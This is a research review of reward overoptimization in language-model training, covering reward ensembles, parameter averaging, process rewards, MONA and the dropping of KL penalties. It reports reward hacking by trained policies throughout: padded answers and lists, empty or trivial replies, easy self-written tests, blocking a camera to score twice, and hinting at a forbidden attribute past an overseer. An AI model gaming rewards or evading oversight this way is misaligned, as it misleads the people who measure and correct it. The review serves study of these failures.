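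*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways of combining the members' scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus λ times the variance, where λ sets the penalty for disagreement. Suppose five members each give an ordinary answer a score of 2, while a strange answer gets 6 from one member and 1 from each of the others. Both answers have a mean of 2, so a policy trained on the mean gains as much by badly fooling one member as by giving the ordinary answer. The strange answer gets only 1 under the minimum. The variance of its scores is 4, so it gets 0 under the third method with λ = 0.5.

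### Early evidence that ensembles work

Coste and colleagues followed the design of Gao and colleagues, using a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of human raters. Most of their ensembles had five reward models of 44 million parameters each, and the policy had 1.4 billion parameters. Because human raters often disagree, they flipped 25% of the gold model's labels at random in half of the experiments.

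In best-of-n sampling with n up to 12,500, the ensembles' final gold scores were about 30% higher than the average single reward model's with clean labels and 75% higher with noisy ones. Using the ensemble's minimum score or penalizing variance led to no observed overoptimization, but using the mean still did when the labels were noisy. Those runs reached a KL divergence of only 8.4 nats, so gold scores under the two cautious methods may peak at a higher divergence or not at all.

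Reinforcement learning optimizes more strongly, and without a KL penalty the cautious ensembles reduced overoptimization but didn't eliminate it. Adding a small penalty of 0.01 eliminated it, whereas a single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably hurt quality. When Coste and colleagues extended training from 3,000 steps to 10,000, the ensembles' gold scores stayed close to their best. They concluded that ensembles remove the need for early stopping.

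The twentyfold difference in penalties overstates how much the commercial stopping point moved. It compares the penalties needed to eliminate overoptimization, but a company wants the best product and can tolerate a little decline. When the researchers picked the penalty that gave each method its best final score, they chose 0.01 for both single reward models and the cautious ensembles. At that penalty, the ensembles scored higher, and their scores stayed flat with further training while the single models' scores fell. When scores are flat, further training doesn't reduce quality, but a company has no reason to continue because training costs money and no longer improves the product.

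Among five reward models trained identically except for their seeds, the one with the worst validation loss didn't overoptimize in best-of-n sampling, while others with better losses did. A company choosing among them by validation loss, the usual test, would have picked the wrong one.

### Why the members make the same mistakes

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less hopeful conclusion using human-labelled comparisons. They suspected that ensemble members built from the same pretrained language model would make similar errors. To test this, they pretrained Google's T5 model five times from different seeds at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each copy five times, giving 25 reward models per task and size.

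On familiar data, the accuracies of the 25 reward models typically differed by less than a percentage point, but the models diverged under optimization. When two 3-billion-parameter reward models scored the same 64 summaries, they ranked the same one highest 43% of the time if they shared a pretrained base and 26% if they didn't. Models with the same base also overrated each other's top choices. The model that selected a summary scored it about 2.2 points above an unselected one. Reward models with the same base scored it 2.0 points higher, and those with a different base scored it 1.7 points higher.

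Ensembles worked better when their members were pretrained separately. In best-of-64 sampling, the chosen summaries beat the starting policy's summaries 85.3% of the time with a single 3-billion-parameter reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble of five that shared a pretrained base, and 90% with an ensemble of five that were pretrained separately.

The researchers also trained policies at several KL penalties. The table gives the penalty that worked best for each kind of reward on the summarization task, with the resulting score from a larger evaluator model in brackets. The ensembles use the mean of their members' rewards.

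| Size of each reward model | Single model | Five members, shared base | Five members, separate bases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 0.1 (−0.40) | 0.1 (−0.39) | 0.03 (−0.34) |
| 770 million | 0.03 (1.51) | 0.03 (1.66) | 0.01 (2.04) |
| 3 billion | 0.01 (1.73) | 0.01 (2.36) | 0.01 (2.37) |

A weaker penalty lets the policy move further, so a weaker best penalty is fairly direct evidence that the peak shifts outward. The best penalty was weaker for larger reward models in every column. Using separate bases also weakened the best penalty at the two smaller sizes, while a shared base raised the score without changing the best penalty. At 3 billion parameters the weakest penalty tested was always best, so the true optimum could be weaker still. However, the penalties were widely spaced and some of the score differences were small. For the smallest ensemble with separate bases, the best penalty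 beat the next best by only 0.02.

The decline was also smaller with an ensemble. Among the smallest reward models, weakening the penalty from its best value to 0.01 led to a drop of 1.39 points for a single model but only 0.47 for the ensemble with separate bases.

None of this eliminated reward hacking. About 8% of the answers in the dialogue data were numbered or bulleted lists, but after training against an ensemble, roughly half were. Summaries doubled in length and copied much longer passages from the original. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became short and omitted numbers, since a vague summary contains fewer claims that could be wrong. Every member of the ensemble gave these habits high scores. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers, but far from the training data the members can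 all extrapolate in the same wrong direction. If all five have learned that slightly longer summaries are slightly better, they will all give a high score to a summary that is far too long.

### Averaging the reward models themselves

An ensemble of five reward models has to score every output five times. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by averaging the parameters of several reward models into a single model, which takes no more compute to run than any one of them. This works only if the models start from the same pretrained base, because otherwise the averaged model is unlikely to work.

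Their theory suggests that parameter averaging also does more than score averaging to filter out features that only some training runs learn. In a simplified network, a feature that each run learns with probability p gets weight p when the developer averages scores, but p² when the developer averages parameters. A feature that appears in 90% of runs therefore outweighs one that appears in 30% by three to one with score averaging and nine to one with parameter averaging. A feature that every run learns keeps its full weight under both methods, so neither helps if all the runs learn to favour length.

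Ramé and colleagues tested the method on summaries and judged quality with a larger reward model. With the averaged reward model, the best KL penalty was weaker than with a single one, the best policies were further from the starting policy, and peak quality was higher. Averaging ten models instead of six delayed the collapse in quality but didn't raise the peak, perhaps because the extra four were less accurate. A company might value that delay as a safety margin even though it wouldn't improve the product.

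*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimization* (2024) describes another way to save computing resources, which is to give one network three scoring heads. This also reduced overoptimization compared with a single reward model. Given what Eisenstein and colleagues found about shared bases, heads that share almost the entire network probably share most of their errors too.

### Larger, hardened and generative reward models

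Larger reward models did better in the controlled comparisons of Gao and of Eisenstein, where the models differed in little besides size. Size is a poor guide to robustness among the reward models that a company can download. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight open reward models with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters by having each choose between good answers and versions altered to exploit known weaknesses. On average, they preferred the good answer between 68% and 84% of the time. The 20-billion-parameter model did worse on most kinds of attack than several smaller ones, including one with 3 billion. Another 3-billion-parameter model chose correctly only 21% of the time, against 50% for random guessing, on "hedge stripping", an attack on the cautious wording in an answer. The models came from different families and had different training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, but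 it shows that choosing a bigger reward model doesn't guarantee a more robust one.

Developers can also train a reward model on outputs designed to fool it. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026), policies trained against these reward models won more comparisons before an AI judge but moved less far from their starting point than policies trained against ordinary ones. This suggests that a better reward doesn't always lead to more optimization. A bad reward moves a policy partly toward hacks, and a better reward removes the incentive for that movement. A company could therefore train for just as long with a better reward and end up closer to the starting point, as measured by KL divergence. The comparison doesn't show when further training on either reward would stop helping, so the company might also have had room to train further.

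A generative reward model is a language model that writes out a judgment of an answer, often with reasons, before scoring it or choosing a winner. It can apply knowledge that a model could not learn from a small set of comparisons. Eisenstein and colleagues used a prompted language model as a second evaluator, and it detected more reward hacking than their evaluator trained on the human comparisons did. But the policy had not trained against that judge, so the result is little evidence of how far a company could safely optimize against it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), argues that once an AI judge supplies the reward, the policy can learn to exploit the judge's blind spots and preferences in language.

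### Fresh labels as the policy changes

A company can keep retraining its reward model on the policy's latest outputs instead of trying to make one reward model robust everywhere. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested this over four rounds of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In each round, the current policy answered 1,000 instructions, a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled pairs of answers, and a new 70-million-parameter reward model learned from the labels. A 410-million-parameter policy then trained against that reward model.

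In the first round, the gold score collapsed and fell below zero once KL divergence passed about 200 nats. When the researchers restarted the policy from its original state each round, the fourth-round scores stayed positive even at high KL divergence. They did so even when each reward model was trained only on the newest labels, so fresh labels help even without an increase in their number. Pooling the labels from all rounds worked better still. The gains flattened after three rounds, and a small amount of overoptimization remained after the fourth with every method.

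This result disagrees with a simple extrapolation from Gao and colleagues' relabelling formula. In that formula, the distance and the gain at the peak both grow in proportion to the number of rounds, so four rounds would give four times the gain of one, with no plateau after three.

The formula assumes that each round continues from the policy the last round produced, which may be part of the problem. When Wolf and colleagues trained this way, the policy overoptimized early and never recovered, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Restarting from the original policy each round was the safest approach, but it gives up the accumulated distance that makes the formula so optimistic. A company that relabels its data still has to avoid overoptimizing in the early rounds or discard the damaged policy.

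Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, consider fully retraining the reward model at every round too demanding in computation. Their method feeds the policy's internal activations into the reward model and updates only a small part of it at each training step. It raised win rates by 5.2% to 8.0% on a standard chat benchmark and by 6.3% on summaries, with little extra computation. The method uses no new labels. For each prompt, it treats the answers that the reward model already scores highest and lowest as the better and worse examples. That can help the reward model follow a changing policy, but if it confidently scores a bad answer highest, the update would reinforce the mistake.

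Wang and colleagues argue that repeated retraining generally carries a similar danger, because policies and evaluators that adapt to each other often develop the same blind spots. Fresh human labels should counteract this when people can recognize the bad answers, but not when people make the same mistake as the reward model.

### What a synthetic gold model hides

Like Gao and colleagues, Coste and Wolf both used a neural network as the gold standard. The gap between proxy and gold can therefore shrink simply because the proxy has learned the gold model's errors, in which case customers would see no improvement.

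The noise was also unrealistically easy to correct, because randomly flipped labels have no pattern and combining several models can cancel much of their effect. Ramé and colleagues note that tired or confused human raters fall back on simple cues such as length, bullet points and politeness. Every model in an ensemble can learn a consistent bias like that, and more labels from the same raters reinforce it. To get labels with less of this bias, a company has to pay for raters with more time or expertise.

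Even an evaluator trained on human comparisons can miss part of the decline in quality. Eisenstein and colleagues' main evaluator was trained on the same data as the reward models it was used to assess, and it missed some of the hacking that their prompted judge detected. When a reward model and an evaluator share errors, quality will usually seem to peak later than it does. A company that relied on that measurement would train past the point where the model served its customers best.

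### What a company would pay for

These methods need very different amounts of computing. Coste and colleagues point out that fine-tuning several copies of an existing model takes little computing compared with pretraining a larger one. Eisenstein and colleagues got their best ensembles by pretraining each member separately, which few companies would pay to do just to improve a reward. All ordinary ensembles also add computing to every training step. If scoring takes a tenth of the computing, replacing one reward model with five raises the total by 40%. *UMM-RM* (2025) notes that reward models that route each input among specialist sub-networks also generally take more computing to run.

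The earlier profit model shows when the extra cost is worthwhile. With p = α = 1, the highest attainable profit is 1/(4(β + c)). Suppose an ensemble halves β and raises c by 40%, from 0.05 to 0.07. If β starts at 0.1, profit rises from 1.67 to 2.08 and the best stopping point moves from 3.3 to 4.2. If β starts at 0.01, profit falls from 4.17 to 3.33, so the ensemble isn't worth buying. Parameter averaging leaves c unchanged and would raise profit from 4.17 to 4.55, before the one-time cost of training the extra reward models. If c starts at 0.005 and also rises by 40%, the ensemble raises profit from 16.7 to 20.8 even when β starts at 0.01. A company with a fairly good reward will therefore pay less for further improvement unless computing also gets cheaper. The halving of β is an assumption, but this pattern doesn't depend on it.

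Relabelling requires more training each round if the labels are pooled. Over four rounds that each add one batch of labels, the reward models train on one, two, three and then four batches, or ten in total, compared with four if each model uses only the newest batch. Wolf and colleagues found that most of the benefit came in the first three rounds, so a company would probably stop there and keep some limit on optimization.

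### How far learned rewards erode restraint

In *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) studied a milder form of best-of-n that picks among the candidates at random, with probability proportional to exp(b × score). With two candidates one point apart, it picks the higher-scoring one 73% of the time at b = 1 and 99% of the time at b = 5. They found that this milder form helps most when the proxy reward is poor. A company that improves its reward therefore has less to gain from mild optimization, as the modest version of the claim predicts.

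The experiments with KL penalties also support the weaker version, in which the stopping point only moves later. With larger reward models, separately pretrained ensembles and averaged parameters, weaker penalties improved results in at least some tests of each. The strong version, in which the stopping point disappears, is supported mainly by flat curves from Coste and colleagues, whose experiments used a synthetic judge, random label errors and a small remaining KL penalty. With human labels, ensembles still rewarded lists and padding because every member had learned to score them highly. As long as the reward comes from judgments of how good an answer looks, a company will probably loosen its limits on optimization as its reward models improve, but it will still lose money if it removes them.

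## Rewarding the steps as well as the result

A model can reach the right answer through bad reasoning. Process supervision is meant to catch this by rewarding the steps of a solution as well as, or instead of, its final result. If it removes a large share of reward error, a company should be able to optimize harder before quality falls.

Suppose two boxes hold two pens each, someone takes one pen away, and a model has to work out how many are left. It writes three steps:

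1. There are 2 boxes with 2 pens in each.
2. 2 boxes + 2 pens = 4 pens.
3. 4 − 1 = 3 pens are left.

The answer is correct, but step 2 adds where it should multiply. With three boxes of four pens, the same method would give 7 pens instead of 12. A program that checks only the final answer would give this solution full reward, and training would make the bad method more common.

To train a process reward model, a developer has people mark the steps of many solutions as correct or incorrect, then trains a language model to predict those marks. An outcome reward model learns only to predict whether the final answer is right. To compare whole solutions, the developer has to combine the step scores into one number. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) multiplies them, which gives the estimated probability that every step is correct. If the steps above scored 0.98,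 0.10 and 0.90, the solution would score 0.09. A solution that multiplied in step 2 might score 0.98, 0.97 and 0.97, or 0.92 overall, and best-of-n sampling would choose it.

### Early comparisons in mathematics

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind trained versions of a 70-billion-parameter model on grade-school math problems. One version learned only from whether its final answers were right, and another learned to imitate people's worked solutions. They got similar shares of final answers wrong, 23.5% and 22.3%. But when the final answer was right, the first version's solution contained a wrong step 19.8% of the time, compared with 11.4% for the second. In one solution, a daily count of face masks was correctly doubled to cover two days, but the stated reason was that "there are 2 days in a day".

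When Uesato and colleagues used reward models for reinforcement learning, step labels gave no clear advantage. Final-answer error was 12.9% with a process reward model and 12.7% with an outcome reward model, and the rates of wrong steps were also close. The outcome reward model seems to have learned to check steps without step labels. Its predictions matched human judgments of the steps 85% of the time, but matched the outcome labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. The researchers caution that this may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step usually spoils the answer. In other tasks, bad behaviour can improve the measured outcome, as when manipulating users raises their reported satisfaction.

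Given these results, a company that sold only answers would have had little reason to pay for step labels, while one that sold tutoring would have had good reason to. The study can't show whether step scores hold up better under stronger selection, because it always used 96 samples per problem.

Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI tested that on harder competition problems, using about 800,000 human step labels and models fine-tuned from GPT-4. They sampled up to 1,860 solutions per problem. The process reward model chose correct solutions more often than the outcome reward model at every number of samples, and its lead widened as the number grew. At its best, it chose a correct solution for 78.2% of the test problems. On recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions per question, it chose a correct one for 72.9% of questions, compared with 63.8% for the outcome reward model.

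The two reward models were trained on different solutions, which could have explained the gap. So the researchers ran a smaller comparison on identical solutions, with the large process reward model labeling them in place of people. Process supervision still did better at every amount of training data tested when the reward models chose among 500 solutions.

So step scoring did keep helping as the number of samples grew, and a company using it could profitably draw more samples per question. The result is weaker evidence about training, because drawing 1,860 samples corresponds to a KL divergence of only about 6.5 nats, and Lightman and colleagues deliberately did no reinforcement learning. A widening lead also doesn't show where quality would peak. In the best-of-n formula, either a higher α or a lower β widens the lead, but the peak depends only on their ratio.

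Lightman and colleagues describe their result as a negative "alignment tax". Safer methods often reduce performance somewhat, which discourages companies from adopting them, but process supervision, which they consider safer, also performed better. A company might therefore adopt it for profit. The company would then also have a reason to search harder, so adopting a safer reward and limiting optimization are separate decisions.

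### What happened when developers trained on step scores

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model, lists process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts. DeepSeek argues that steps in general reasoning are hard to define and hard to check, since automatic labels may be poor and human labelling doesn't scale. It adds that a learned process reward model "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and that retraining it takes more computing and complicates the work. DeepSeek still found such models good at choosing among finished answers, which fits Lightman's results.

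DeepSeek could have kept the process reward and stopped training early, but it relied on rule-based rewards for reasoning tasks instead. This suggests that developers limit optimization against a hackable reward only when they can't switch to one that is harder to hack, though one company's choice can't prove it.

*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) traced much of the hacking to how reinforcement learning adds up step scores. The usual method credits each step with the sum of the rewards from that step onward. If every step scores 0.9, a ten-step solution earns 9 and a three-step solution earns 2.7, even if they are equally good. In their experiments, steps that planned the solution scored higher than steps that carried it out, so the policy learned to plan without solving anything.

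Their remedy is to score a solution by its worst step. Both solutions in the example then earn 0.9, and extra steps bring no extra reward. With summed scores, training collapsed at step 25. With the worst-step rule, it stayed stable until about step 270, when the share of correct answers fell sharply while the process reward kept rising. The policy had learned to reply with something like "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or with nothing. The reward model scored each step using only the text up to that point, so it gave these harmless openings high scores whether or not a solution followed.

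This single experiment illustrates the modest version of the claim. Using the same reward model better pushed the point of failure about ten times further out, but Cheng and colleagues still saw reward hacking in every run that used process rewards alone. They also reported scores from the best checkpoint saved during training, so their results already depend on stopping in time.

Adding correct answers for a tenth of the problems kept training about as stable as it was with correct answers for all of them. It also gave the best average on five mathematics benchmarks for each of the three models the researchers trained. For the strongest model, nearly all of that gain came from one benchmark, where accuracy rose from 60% to 82.5%. But training with the mixture still collapsed at step 365 when the researchers doubled the weight on process rewards for another model. About five updates earlier,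 the policy had begun to produce long, repetitive solutions that the answer checker accepted.

Later work has mostly delayed the problem or changed its form. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), a reward model trained without step labels substantially delayed hacking, and the policy stayed closer to its starting point. In a further experiment, the trivial answers disappeared, but the policy hacked the reward by writing its full solution as one long step. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes a policy that failed a problem, appended a different, already solved problem, and received full reward from a model that judged the whole response. Developers can patch such hacks one at a time. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model earned process reward by repeating the same critique until the researchers told the grader to check for repetition.

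*When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) trained a video-editing agent with a process reward whose weight was reduced to zero between updates 20 and 30, leaving only the outcome reward. When the weight stayed constant, the agent kept gathering evidence but often stopped before committing to a result, and its outcome reward fell after update 30. With the reduced weight, the agent finished with an average score of 0.568 on three types of task, about the same as the 0.559 from training on outcomes alone. It also kept some habits the process reward had encouraged, such as reflecting more often. In effect, the researchers stopped optimizing the process reward early while continuing to train the agent.

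### Approving steps without rewarding their consequences

Process supervision can also limit optimization. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the rewards that follow it, so a policy can learn an early action only because it makes a later reward easier to get. Adding step scores doesn't remove this incentive, because the policy still gains from whatever raises its later scores.

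*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, proposes a training method that does remove it. MONA stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. After each action, the agent receives any immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. Nothing that happens later affects the training signal for that action. The agent can still learn to carry out long plans, but only by taking steps that the overseer expects to help. An early step that secretly prepares a later hack earns nothing extra when the hack succeeds.

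In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. A second model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the task they covered. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the first model learned to write correct but very easy tests, such as tests that all had the same expected output. Its code passed them and received a high reward, but did badly on a separate set of high-quality tests. MONA produced better code despite a lower measured reward. Both methods used the same step scores, so the difference came from how far back training passed the credit. The starting point was artificial, because the researchers had told the model that it was a bad programmer so that training would have room to improve it.

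The protection depends on where the approval comes from. In another experiment, a model summarized loan applications without mentioning nationality, then decided whether to grant the loan. When the approval was based on the measured result of a decision by a frozen copy of the model, the model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summary. An overseer has to judge whether a plan looks sensible without waiting to see if it works. MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that take a single step, such as code that detects each test and prints the expected output.

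The drawback is that an agent trained with MONA won't learn good strategies that its overseer can't appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts took it for a blunder and only later saw that it was brilliant, so a human overseer would probably not have approved it. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that agents trained with MONA will, almost by definition, earn less measured reward than those trained the ordinary way. They advised against using it on the systems of early 2025 and preferred to monitor those systems more closely.

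Farquhar and colleagues also varied how many future steps training optimized over. They used a small simulated world in which an agent pushes boxes into a hole watched by a camera. With a long enough horizon, the agent blocked the camera so that it could score twice. With accurate approval, the agent did the task properly even when training looked only one step ahead, but with noisier approval it needed a longer horizon to perform well. If this carries over to real products, which nobody has shown, better supervision would let a company optimize over fewer future steps without losing performance. In the earlier profit model, by contrast, a better reward moves the stopping point later.

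### Measuring the harm from a flawed step checker

Most experiments can't measure exactly how wrong a process reward is, because nobody has a perfect judge of reasoning. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task that does have a perfect judge. A program allows or blocks an action based on ten features, such as the tool requested and the user's role, and a model has to explain the decision by naming the features that caused it. There are only 124,416 combinations of feature values, so the researchers could calculate exactly which features mattered in each case.

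The true reward is high when an explanation names the features needed for the decision and few others. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps against the exact verifier and seven kinds of verifier that each made errors at one stage. The model's true reward was 0.731 before training. Where the table gives two results, they come from runs with different random seeds.

| Verifier | What is wrong with it | True reward after training |
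|---|---|---|
| Exact | Nothing | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Outdated rules | One of the program's rules is missing | 0.875, 0.840 |
| AI judge | A language model identifies the named features | 0.865 |
| Coarse features | Similar features count as the same | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Random errors, 5% | Each feature has a 5% chance of being misread | 0.821 |
| Random errors, 15% | The same, with a 15% chance | 0.678, 0.648 |
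| Random errors, 30% | The same, with a 30% chance | 0.641 |
| Outcome only | Ignores the reasons | 0.714 |
| Recall only | No penalty for irrelevant features | 0.692 |
| Sufficiency | Rewards any set of features that settles the decision | 0.667, 0.639 |

The sufficiency verifier is an example of a plausible step reward that fails. If three features determine a decision, an explanation that names those three and five irrelevant ones still gets full marks. Its true score would be about 0.55, because only three of the eight features matter. The policy learned to pad its explanations with irrelevant features. In one run, the verifier's score reached 0.940 on new cases while the true reward fell to 0.667.

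The outcome-only verifier failed differently. Almost every attempt stated the right decision and so earned full reward. The training method relies on differences in reward between attempts, and in 137 of 150 steps there were none. A company in this position would pay for computing on those steps without improving its model.

The verifier with outdated rules gave scores that were far too low, but it did little harm because it still mostly ranked better explanations above worse ones. Arunkumar and colleagues measure ranking quality by the selection error, the chance that a verifier prefers the worse of two explanations. In their main set of runs, the true reward lost relative to exact training was roughly c·s·u, where s is the selection error, u is the share of training steps with a usable signal, and c was 1.81 for verifiers that scored too generously and 0.77 for those that scored too harshly.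 With s = 0.2 and u = 0.6, the loss would be 0.22 for a generous verifier and 0.09 for a harsh one. Generous verifiers do more damage because they reward bad behavior that the policy can learn, while harsh ones mostly fail to reward good attempts.

The size of the loss differed in a second implementation. The sufficiency verifier caused a loss of 0.218 in the original runs but only 0.017 to 0.096 in ten later ones. Generous verifiers still did more damage in the later runs, although the estimate of how much more ranged from no difference to about ten times. A company could therefore use such an audit to decide which verifier to train against, but not to calculate when to stop. The runs were also short. Cheng's worst-step rule looked sound for more than 200 training steps before the policy broke it, so a verifier that does no harm in 150 steps may still fail later.

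### When a company would train harder, and when it would hold back

Step scores justify harder optimization when they rank solutions correctly and the developer can check the result independently. Mathematics meets both conditions, but the independent check then prevents many of the hacks, while the step scores mainly save computing. Cheng and colleagues reached the same accuracy with process rewards in about 30% of the training steps that verifiable rewards needed. A company would use step scores for that speed, then reduce their weight once they became misleading.

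Mild optimization makes more commercial sense when an agent can influence how its results are measured. Uesato and colleagues imagine an assistant rewarded for users' total satisfaction, which might steer people towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. A support agent could likewise lower a customer's expectations at the start of a conversation to get a better rating at the end. A company that relied on those ratings would see them rise until customers began to leave. The company could remove the incentive by having a reviewer approve each message and giving the agent no credit for the final rating. It would then lose any clever approach that the reviewer failed to recognize, and it has little reason to accept that loss where a program can reliably check the result.

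## Automatic checking and the dropping of limits on training

In 2025 several developers who trained models with verifiable rewards, such as automatic checks of mathematical answers, removed the KL penalty. This is what one would expect if better rewards erode restraint, but the developers gave several reasons for removing it, some of them unrelated to trust in the reward.

### How training on checked answers works

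Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards often uses an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek used to train R1. It repeats four steps:

1. The policy writes a group of answers to the same question.
2. A program checks each answer and gives it a reward, such as 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
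4. The algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

Suppose the policy writes eight answers and two are correct. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.43. Each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75/0.43 = 1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25/0.43 = −0.58. The update pushes toward each correct answer about three times as strongly as it pushes away from each wrong one.

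As with the outcome-only verifier described earlier, the policy learns nothing from a group of answers that all earn the same reward. If the policy answers correctly with probability p, a group of eight answers contains both right and wrong ones with probability 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸. This probability is 90% when p is 0.25, 34% when p is 0.95, and 8% when p is 0.99. If the company keeps training on the same questions, even a flawless checker therefore becomes almost useless as the policy improves.

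GRPO limits changes to the policy in two ways. Clipping removes the incentive to make a token (a word or part of a word) more likely once its probability has risen by a set proportion, commonly 20%, since the policy wrote the answer. A token with a probability of 1% can then rise to about 1.2% in one round. It could reach 90% after 25 rounds, so clipping limits the speed of change but not the total distance. The KL penalty restricts the policy's distance from a reference policy, normally the starting one.

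### Why developers loosened the KL penalty

DeepSeek kept the KL penalty but made it weak. *DeepSeek-R1* reports a KL coefficient of 0.001 for R1-Zero, a version of the model trained by reinforcement learning alone. A policy 100 nats from its reference would lose 0.1 from its objective, while the gap in advantage between a right and a wrong answer in the example above is 2.3. DeepSeek also replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps. It explained that a policy can move far from its original reference over thousands of steps, and that updating the reference balances exploration against stability.

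Moving the reference weakens the penalty further. A policy that fully optimizes a reward R under a penalty coefficient β gives each answer its reference probability times exp(R/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Making this policy the new reference and optimizing again multiplies by another exp(R/β). Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) point out in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that i rounds therefore give the same result as one round with a coefficient of β/i. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, or 26 rounds of 400. If each round had reached its optimum, which is unlikely, the effective coefficient for moving away from the original model would have been about 0.00004.

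*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), which introduced a variant called Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), drops the penalty. It argues that a rule-based verifier, unlike a reward model, can be trusted on unfamiliar outputs, "eliminating the concerns of distributional shift". It adds that dropping the penalty saves the memory and computing needed to run the reference model, and may improve performance.

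*DAPO* (2025), by researchers at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, gives a different reason for dropping the KL penalty. It argues that training on human preferences is meant to adjust a model without moving it far, but a model learning to reason at length has to move far, so "this restriction is not necessary". The team also distrusted learned rewards, and cited reward hacking when it chose to score only final answers. It had a language model rewrite the questions so that every answer was an integer, which a program can read without mistakes. But the team didn't connect this distrust to the KL penalty, and it didn't test the penalty's removal separately. It credits five other changes with raising accuracy on the AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 30% to 50%.

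ProRL (2025), a method for prolonged training, keeps a KL penalty and resets the reference policy when progress stalls. According to Ackermann and colleagues, the resets were originally meant to stop the KL term from dominating the reward. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that in one long run without a reset, scores on programming-contest problems dropped sharply. In others, progress stalled and the KL divergence suddenly rose. Resetting both the reference policy and the optimizer's state restored stability.

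A company that drops the penalty because it trusts its checker should restore it if the checker turns out to be unreliable, but a company that drops it to save memory has no such reason to. In the earlier profit model, the second company has reduced its computing cost, c, without improving its reward.

### DeepSeek's two stopping points

DeepSeek trained on both kinds of reward, which allows a comparison within one company. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps on rule-based rewards. The last stage of R1's training lasted 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek used its learned reward models for helpfulness and safety only in the final 400. It said that more steps with these models might lead to reward hacking. In one test, the helpfulness reward kept rising while the model's score on programming-contest problems fell.

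DeepSeek's training is close to a direct observation of where a company chooses to stop. The company had the same rivals and similar chips for both kinds of training, but it trained for 26 times as many steps on the reward it trusted more. For tasks such as writing, where it had no reliable signal, it relied on human-annotated examples and ran reinforcement learning for only hundreds of steps.

The factor of 26 probably overstates the effect of reward quality. R1 had already gone through several training stages before DeepSeek introduced the preference rewards, so it may have had less left to learn. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, explains that preference rewards came later because early reasoning skills are fragile, and rule-based rewards could build them up safely first. The last stage also brought large gains quickly, raising the win rate on AlpacaEval,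 a test in which an AI judge compares chat answers, from 62% to 88%. DeepSeek may have stopped partly because it already had most of the improvement it wanted.

### How much training developers now do

In early 2025, reinforcement learning was a small part of the cost of a model like R1. Training R1 cost about $294,000 on top of the roughly $6 million spent on the base model, or about 5% as much, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. DeepSeek had done little reinforcement learning on software engineering because the tests that provided a verifiable reward took too long to run at scale.

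A year later, Cursor, a company with a much narrower product, had gone well beyond this proportion. Cursor makes a code editor and trains its own coding model, Composer. In February 2026, it announced in *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) that it had scaled reinforcement learning 20 times further than for Composer 1, released a few months earlier, using the same pretrained model. Post-training used more computing than the base model's pretraining. Cursor reported that coding ability kept improving and described the gains from further scaling as predictable.

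The change from 5% to more than 100% doesn't measure industry growth, because one figure compares dollars and the other compares computing. The announcement also didn't name Composer 1.5's base model, which may have been much cheaper to pretrain than DeepSeek's. The twentyfold increase is more informative because it compares two versions of one company's product.

Cursor kept the KL penalty as it scaled up, but changed how it estimated the divergence. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), published the following month, describes training that still used KL divergence for regularization. Let r be an output's probability under the reference policy divided by its probability under the current one. Many open-source programs average r − 1 − log r over the sampled outputs, while Cursor averages −log r. Both give the right answer on average. But if one sampled output has r = 1,000, the first formula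 gives 992 and the second gives −6.9, so a single output can dominate the first estimate. The first formula varies less when the two policies are close, so Cursor's choice suggests that it expected its policy to move far from the reference.

Cursor also left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, as Dr. GRPO does. Suppose all eight answers to a question are correct, but one loses 0.01 for a minor fault of style. The division would give that answer an advantage of −2.6, the same as if it had been wrong and the other seven right, so the algorithm would optimize for a trivial preference as hard as for correctness.

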